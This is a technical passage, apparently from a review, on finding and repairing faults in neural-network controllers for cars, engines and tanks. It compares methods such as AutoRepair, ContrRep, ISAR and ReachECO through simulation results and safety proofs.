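2. Move the commands in the successful table back towards the original ones, one step at a time. Keep each step if the run still satisfies the requirement.
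3. Report the entries that still differ. The original commands there are the cause, and the new ones are a possible correction.

The test case was a car in a valley that has to reach the top of the right-hand hill in under 110 time steps. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must first climb the left-hand hill to gain speed. A neural controller failed to do this in time. Lu and colleagues divided position and speed into 252 cells and the command into 20 levels, and found three adjusted tables that each got the car to the top in time when used in place of the controller. After step 2, the first table still differed from the original controller in 153 cells.

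This is stronger evidence than a suspiciousness score, because the simulation confirms that different commands would have prevented the failure. But changing 61% of the table does not give a precise diagnosis, and some of the changes are unnecessary. A run of fewer than 110 steps uses at most 110 cells, so at least 43 of the 153 changes can't affect the successful run. Lu and colleagues present a proof that no smaller set would work, but their procedure goes through the table only once, and a cell that mattered when the program checked it may become irrelevant after later changes alter the car's path. A second pass that restores every unused cell would remove these unnecessary changes.

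If step 1 finds nothing, Lu and colleagues conclude that the cause probably lies elsewhere, for example in the environment or another component. After 3,838 random tables without a success, they can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of all tables would work. This is weak evidence that the controller is not at fault, because there are 20²⁵² possible tables and 0.1% of them is still a number with 325 digits. Lu and colleagues make the same point about their search. For the cruise control, a single simulation with full braking is a more direct test.

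The correction covers only one starting state and may cause failures from others. The table also grows quickly with the number of inputs. With 20 ranges per input, a cruise-control network with three inputs needs 8,000 cells, and an air-fuel network with four needs 160,000. Going back through the valley car's table took 83 minutes even with the faster of two methods.

*Causal policy ranking* (2021) also works with behaviour and ranks an agent's individual decisions by counterfactual comparison. It uses suspiciousness scores as a baseline. Earlier work tested such rankings by keeping the agent's highly ranked decisions and replacing the rest with random ones.

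The cause of a violation can also lie in the test scenario. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, studied 32 crashes of a neural-controlled car on a track with 6 to 15 obstacles. They removed obstacles and repeated the run to find the smallest set that still produced the same crash. The median size of this set was two obstacles on the simplest tracks and three on the most crowded. Their program ignores obstacles that the car never detected, and it doesn't count a collision with a different obstacle as the same failure.

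That last rule would also improve suspiciousness scores. The cruise control's combined requirement can fail because of the gap or the speed. Pooling both kinds of failing run mixes weights that cause late braking with weights that cause the car to overshoot the chosen speed. An engineer can avoid this by sorting the failing runs by the condition they violate and computing a separate ranking for each group.

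## Repairing the controller

A ranking of suspicious weights suggests which ones an engineer should adjust first, but not what their new values should be. The repaired network must pass the runs that the original failed and still pass those that the original passed. The second requirement is hard to meet because the same weights produce the commands in every run.

Because no single command has a known correct value, a repair program has to try changes in the closed loop and check whether the whole run improves.

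Even then, passing the run that failed before doesn't prove that the fault is gone. For example, Controller B in the heated room raises its command as the room gets warmer. With 0 °C outside, it breaks the limit of 20.5 °C at the fifth step. Lowering its basic command from 2.1 to 2.0 repairs this run, since the room then stays at exactly 20 °C. But the controller still raises its command as the room warms, and with 1 °C outside the room again exceeds the limit at the fifth step. To remove the fault, the engineer has to change the slope of the command against room temperature.

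### Retraining, patching and editing

The simplest repair is to train the network further, for example by reinforcement learning with robustness as the reward. This requires no diagnosis, but it changes every weight. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) trained cruise-control networks for an additional 200,000 time steps. The training was unstable, the reward fell sharply in some cases, and none of the networks was safe in every test run afterward.

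If a safe expert exists, such as a model predictive controller, the network can learn from the expert's commands in the states where it failed. Some methods of this kind keep the weights as close as possible to their old values to limit side effects. Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2025) point out in *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation* that a small change in the weights can still break a run that used to pass.

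Without an expert, AutoRepair searches for better commands for each failing run and then trains the network on them. ContrRep instead edits only a few suspicious weights directly.

### From an unsafe run to a retrained network

AutoRepair, which Lyu and colleagues presented in 2023, works as follows:

1. Simulate the closed loop on many random input signals and record the states and commands.
2. In each run that violates the requirement, find the moments when the violation begins and ends.
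3. Search for a patch, which is a series of commands that temporarily replaces the network's own. It must start no later than the violation and end no later than the violation does.
4. Run the simulation again, with the network in control before and after the patch. If another violation appears, patch that as well.
5. Add the states and commands of the repaired run to the training data and retrain the network.

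In one example, a car brakes too late and comes within 5 metres of the car ahead. The patch makes the car brake earlier, and the network learns from the new run which commands would have kept a safe distance.

Each patch has six parameters: its start, its end and four command values connected by straight lines. For each violation, a genetic algorithm tries about 400 patches to maximize robustness while minimizing changes to the original commands. These aims conflict, so the algorithm returns a set of compromises, and AutoRepair needs a rule for choosing one. "MinSat" takes the patch that only just satisfies the requirement, "Similar" takes the satisfying patch closest to the original commands, and "Random" takes any satisfying patch.

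The experiments covered the cruise control, the air-fuel control and the water tank, with two feedforward networks for each. Lyu and colleagues used 10,000 random runs per network for the repair and 1,000 separate ones for testing. The table gives the share of test runs that met the requirement.

| Network (hidden layers × neurons) | Original | MinSat | Similar | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 3 × 10 | 97.4% | 76.0% | 97.9% | 97.1% |
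| Cruise control, 3 × 30 | 84.1% | 96.7% | 81.9% | 72.3% |
| Air-fuel control, 3 × 15 | 85.4% | 83.7% | 96.3% | 99.6% |
| Air-fuel control, 3 × 30 | 85.5% | 91.9% | 81.5% | 90.3% |
| Water tank, 3 × 5 | 84.0% | 85.8% | 85.9% | 92.5% |
| Water tank, 3 × 15 | 97.7% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.1% |

Six of the 18 retrained networks did worse than the originals, two for each retraining rule. In the worst case, failures rose from 26 to 240 per 1,000 runs. The paper's conclusion that AutoRepair repairs unsafe controllers effectively depends on picking the best rule for each network after seeing the results. An engineer could also retrain with all three rules and keep the best network, but would then need new runs to measure its failure rate. Even the best rule prevented only five failures per 1,000 runs for the smaller cruise-control network and four for the larger water-tank network.

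It's also unclear how much of the change comes from the patches. Retraining can produce a better or worse network by chance, and Lyu and colleagues mention the quality of retraining as a possible cause of the failures. Retraining each network several times, with and without the patched runs, would separate the effect of the patches from chance.

The patches may also contain commands that the network cannot determine from its inputs. The search uses the complete input signal, so a patch can make the car brake three seconds before the lead car does. The network's inputs at that point may be the same as in runs where the lead car doesn't brake. If the training data contain the command −3 m/s² once and 0 nine times for the same inputs, a network that minimises the squared error learns −0.3 m/s², which is too weak to prevent the violation and unnecessary in the other nine cases.

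Finding patches for one unsafe run took between 3 and 11 minutes on average, depending on the network. For the larger cruise-control network's 1,800 unsafe runs, this took almost 12 days of computing time, although several machines can share the work. The patches mostly did little harm to other aspects of performance. With the larger cruise-control network, for example, the car drove about as far and as fast as before. However, the larger air-fuel network's average error grew.

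### Searching for new weight values

ContrRep (2024) starts from a list of suspicious weights and a set of 100 tests. Lyu and colleagues score each candidate network by the share of tests it passes:

fitness = number of tests passed / number of tests

The search uses differential evolution, which maintains a population of candidates, each a list of new values for the suspicious weights. To create a new candidate, the algorithm adds part of the difference between two candidates to a third. For example, if three candidates set a weight to 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the new value might be 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.6. The algorithm then mixes the result with an existing candidate and keeps either the mixture or the existing candidate, whichever passes more tests.

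The population has five candidates per weight and evolves for 50 generations. With 10 suspicious weights, this takes 50 × 50 × 100 = 250,000 simulations. At two seconds each, which is typical of AutoRepair's plants, the search would take almost six days on one machine.

Lyu and colleagues took four networks that passed all 100 tests and randomly changed 10 randomly chosen weights in each, so that each network passed fewer than 60. They then gave the search either only these 10 weights or these plus two or four correct ones, to imitate imprecise fault localisation. The table shows average pass rates over ten repairs and, after the slash, the share of previously passing tests that the repair broke.

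| Network | Before repair | 10 faulty weights | + 2 correct | + 4 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 3 × 15 | 20% | 80.6% / 0.7% | 83.8% / 0% | 91.5% / 0% |
| Cruise control, 3 × 30 | 24% | 80.5% / 0% | 81.4% / 0% | 73.2% / 0% |
| Air-fuel control, 3 × 15 | 52% | 71.6% / 5.8% | 78.0% / 7.7% | 82.6% / 2.3% |
| Air-fuel control, 4 × 15 | 35% | 72.9% / 15.9% | 43.8% / 34.9% | 59.6% / 36.0% |

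Pass rates rose in every case, a better record than AutoRepair's, although the two experiments used different faults and requirements. The 59.6% pass rate listed for the larger air-fuel network with four correct weights is doubtful, because the paper's counts of repaired and broken tests imply about 46%.

The repairs broke many air-fuel tests because the fitness function counts only the total number of tests passed. A candidate that repairs 20 tests and breaks 10 scores the same as one that repairs 10 and breaks none. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that some users would find this unacceptable and leave a version that protects passing tests to future work. The repairs broke almost no cruise-control tests, but the faulty networks passed only 20 and 24 to begin with, so there were few to break.

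### Why the search seldom restores the original weight

No average in the table reaches 100%, although restoring the original weights would be a perfect repair. The search usually can't reach those weights because ContrRep keeps the sign of each weight and allows only values between half and twice the faulty one. For example, if a fault changed a weight from 0.4 to −0.5, the search can only try values from −1 to −0.25.

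Suppose the original and faulty values are both uniformly distributed over the same range, centered on zero. They have the same sign half of the time, and in half of those cases they differ by no more than a factor of two. The search can therefore reach the original value for one weight in four, and for all 10 weights at once in about one case in a million. It has to find other values that compensate for the faults.

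This can fail for Controller B. The repair can lower its slope from 0.2 only to 0.1, whereas Controller A has a slope of −0.4. At 0.1, the room still warms by a tenth of a degree at every step and exceeds its limit at the sixth step instead of the fifth. If the slope is the only suspicious weight, no permitted value repairs the controller.

A narrow range makes sense for a trained network whose weights are nearly right, because it limits the side effects. It suits this experiment poorly because the injected faults can have any size and either sign. Trying several ranges would show how much of the remaining failure comes from the choice of range.

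The range may also explain why adding correct weights helped two of the networks. Lyu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the larger population, which grows with the number of weights. But extra weights also give the search more ways to compensate for weights it can't restore. Repeating the repair with a fixed population size would show which explanation is right.

### Skipping tests to save time

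A faster variant of ContrRep uses robustness to avoid most of the simulations. It runs each candidate on the failing tests in order of difficulty, starting with the one that was closest to passing. Once the candidate fails one, the program skips the harder tests and counts them as failures. It runs the passing tests starting with the narrowest pass. Once the candidate passes one, the program skips the tests with larger margins and counts them as passes.

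With exact localisation, this cut the number of simulations from 250,000 to between 40,000 and 109,000. Pass rates changed by no more than about three percentage points on three networks, but fell from 72.9% to 50.7% on the larger air-fuel network. The faster variant did slightly better on the larger cruise-control network, where Lyu and colleagues found that the full search had settled on candidates that repaired the hardest tests but not the easy ones.

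A test that passes by a large margin can still fail after the weights are changed. Changing a weight that matters only at high speed may break a test that passes comfortably on an open road, but it can't affect one that passes narrowly in slow traffic. On the smaller air-fuel network with four correct weights on the list, the faster variant broke 20.4% of the passing tests, compared with 2.3% for the full search.

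### Perfect scores on familiar tests

Tactical's repair experiment has much better results. Lyu and colleagues gave ContrRep all the weights of the neurons that Tactical had ranked as most suspicious. They repaired 12 networks with one to three injected faults, which had passed between 12% and 85% of their tests. All 12 passed every test afterwards. So did six networks whose faults came from ordinary training:

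| Network with real faults | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, gap and speed | 89% | 100% |
| Cruise control, recovery of the gap | 55% | 100% |
| Air-fuel control, permanent limit | 60% | 100% |
| Air-fuel control, recovery | 53% | 100% |
| Water tank | 66% | 100% |
| Steam condenser | 85% | 100% |

The six real cases are the most relevant evidence that editing weights can repair a badly trained controller, but they don't show that Tactical found the right neurons. Three neurons in a network with layers of 15 have 45 incoming weights, and adjusting that many weights might let the search reach 100% with almost any choice of neurons. Lyu and colleagues report no repairs of randomly chosen neurons for comparison.

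Both ContrRep experiments also measure success on the same 100 tests that guide the search. Neither describes a separate test set or a new falsification run on the repaired networks. Tactical's search tries about 2,000 candidates. If each failed in 5% of all runs, and their failures were unrelated, about 12 would pass all 100 tests by luck. A repaired network with a perfect score could therefore still fail in several percent of all runs. AutoRepair's results are more modest, but its 1,000 separate test runs make them easier to trust.

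### Protecting what already works

Lu and colleagues turn the preservation of working behaviour into a strict condition. Their method, ISAR (incremental simulated annealing repair), maximises the number of repaired starting states, provided that no starting state with a proven guarantee loses it:

1. Divide the starting states into small regions and try to prove each one safe with a reachability tool. Protect the proven regions.
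2. Simulate sample states from every region. Put the regions with failures on a list, starting with those closest to passing.
3. Take the first region on the list and add small random changes to the network's weights. Simulated annealing decides which changes to keep.
4. Reject any change that makes a protected sample fail.
5. Protect the newly repaired regions as well, and move on to the next one.
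6. At the end, run the reachability tool again on all regions.

The score in step 3 is

average robustness in the failing region + λ × average ln(robustness) in the protected regions

where λ sets the importance of protection. The logarithm penalises narrow margins heavily. When a protected run's margin shrinks from 1 to 0.1, its logarithm falls from 0 to −2.3, and at a margin of 0.01 it is −4.6. The search therefore avoids changes that bring protected runs close to failure, even before step 4 would reject them.

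Lu and colleagues tested ISAR on an underwater vehicle that has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds, and on a car that has to climb out of a valley. ISAR repaired 81.4% of the failing regions for the vehicle and 23.5% for the car, without losing any proven region. None of the other methods they tested kept all the guarantees.

Some working behaviour remains unprotected, however. If the tool can't prove a region safe but none of its samples fail, the region is neither protected nor listed for repair. ISAR can break such a region without violating its own condition. During the search, ISAR also protects only samples, so the guarantee depends on the final proof. Lu and colleagues write that no protected region failed that proof in their case studies.

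ISAR's regions don't suit the Simulink benchmarks, where the danger usually comes from the input signal rather than the starting state. If the lead car's acceleration has ten control points and each has ten ranges, there are ten billion regions. The vehicle example had 2,000, and computing time grows with the square of the number of regions. The reachability tool also needs the plant's equations. But the logarithm and the rule against breaking protected samples need only simulations, so an engineer could add both to ContrRep.

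### Repairs that come with a proof

Kresse and colleagues' ReachECO starts from a failed proof instead of a failed simulation. It works with controllers that divide the state space into cells and give one fixed command in each. Their networks consist of Boolean circuits, which have this structure. The repair alternates between looking forwards and backwards:

1. Compute the reachable states step by step, as boxes.
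2. If a box leads to an unsafe state, try other commands in its cell.
3. If no command helps, go back one step and look for commands that avoid the box altogether. Continue backwards as far as necessary.
4. Let a solver choose one command per cell so that all the repairs work together and the commands stay close to the original ones.
5. Resume the computation from the earliest step that the repair affects.

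Working backwards from a violation matters because the command that makes it unavoidable often comes well before it. A car that is closing in at 12 m/s and can brake at 3 m/s² needs 24 metres to avoid a collision. If it is 20 metres away, no command can prevent the collision. ReachECO records such states as lost and steers the car away from them.

The patch adds a correction to the network's command in the changed cells and leaves the command unchanged in all other cells. If ReachECO returns a controller, it has proved that controller safe for the period it checked. ReachECO always terminates, but it may not find a repair.

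On a simplified cruise control, ReachECO repaired all five networks and proved that the car never collides under any of them, however long it drives. This took 19 seconds on average and changed the commands in 12.6% of the cells. When Kresse and colleagues supplied the set of lost states in advance, the repair took 2 seconds and changed 8.2%. Repeated fine-tuning and proof with the same information took 25 seconds and changed 96.9%. In another example, a car had no failures in 1,000 simulations, but the proof failed. Changing 39 cells made the proof succeed. Those cells may have contained rare failures, or the original controller may have been safe and the computed boxes too large.

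The simplified cruise control is much easier than MathWorks' model. Its lead car drives at a constant speed, so the gap and the relative speed are the only variables needed. MathWorks' model needs at least five, because each car has its own speed and delayed acceleration. Dividing each variable into 50 ranges gives 2,500 boxes with two variables and over 300 million with five. A proof for MathWorks' model would also have to cover every permitted acceleration of the lead car. In addition, ReachECO can't yet patch the ordinary networks in the Simulink benchmarks.

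Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, use a different kind of proof. A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that is at most zero in every starting state and above zero in every unsafe one. In addition, for some constant λ between 0 and 1, each step must satisfy

B(next state) ≤ λ · B(current state)

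If B starts at or below zero, it can then never rise above zero, so the run never becomes unsafe. For Controller A with 0 °C outside, B = d − 0.5 and λ = 0.5 work, where d is the number of degrees above 20. The next value of B is 0.5d − 0.4, which is less than the permitted 0.5d − 0.25.

Lv and colleagues consider a controller whose certificate becomes invalid when a new obstacle appears. They first adjust only the last layer of the network that represents B. If this fails, they adjust the controller too, and as a last resort they retrain both, but only around the obstacle. The method handled all the new obstacles on four small benchmarks and lowered the average reward by 16.2%. They report that it was on average 17.3 times as fast as complete retraining, but this average covers only the three cases in which complete retraining succeeded, where the speedup ranged from 3.5 to 26 times.

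This method repairs controllers that were safe until their surroundings changed, whereas falsification finds faults in controllers that were never safe. The method also requires equations in which a small change of state has a limited effect, so a controller that suddenly switches the target air-fuel ratio from 14.7 to 12.5, as Toyota's does, would need special treatment.

Simulink models are closer to black-box plants, whose equations are unknown. In *Neural control and certificate repair via runtime monitoring*, Yu, Zikelic and Henzinger (2025) watch the running system for violations and retrain both the controller and its certificate on them. This raised the safety rate on two control tasks for autonomous systems. Without the plant's equations, however, nobody can prove that the new certificate is valid.

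### Falsify, localise, repair and falsify again

The evaluations of AutoRepair, ContrRep and Tactical each cover part of the work, but none describes a search for new violations in the repaired network. A full cycle for a Simulink controller would need these steps:

1. Fix the requirement, the permitted inputs and the simulation budget, and keep them the same throughout.
2. Falsify the controller with more than one algorithm. Remove counterexamples that no controller could avoid, for example by replaying the cruise-control tests with full braking.
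3. Collect failing runs, including variations of each counterexample, and passing runs, including narrow passes. Set some of each aside.
4. Localise the fault with the remaining runs, separately for each condition that fails.
5. Repair the network, and reject any candidate that breaks a passing run.
6. Check the repaired network on the runs from step 3 that the repair didn't use, and on all its other requirements.
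7. Falsify it again with the original algorithms and budget. Add any new counterexamples to the collection and return to step 4.
8. When the search finds nothing more, estimate the failure rate with new random runs.

Step 7 is needed even when the repaired network passes the old counterexamples, because it may fail on other inputs. In the heated-room example, Controller B passes the original test at 0 °C after the first repair, but a new search soon finds a violation at 1 °C. The second repair changes the slope to −0.4. A proof like the one for Controller A then shows that the room always stays within its limit, as long as the outdoor temperature never exceeds 2 °C.

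Keeping the simulation budget constant makes the searches before and after the repair comparable. If an algorithm found violations in 15 of 30 runs before the repair and in none afterwards, violations have become harder to find. That result would mean little if the second search had used a tenth of the simulations or a different input format.

Repair takes up most of the computing time in each cycle. At two seconds per simulation, a search of 36,000 runs, the number Song and colleagues used per controller, takes 20 hours, and each cycle needs two such searches. ContrRep's 250,000 simulations take 139 hours. A cycle therefore takes about a week on a single machine, but the candidates in each generation are independent, so 50 machines could finish the repair in under three hours.

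An engineer also needs a rule for when to stop repairing a network. If several rounds of repair only replace old failures with new ones, the cause may lie outside the weights. For example, the network in MathWorks' DDPG cruise control does not receive the gap to the car ahead as an input. Editing its weights could make the car drive more slowly in general, but the engineer has to add the input and train a new network to make the car react in time to a slower one ahead.
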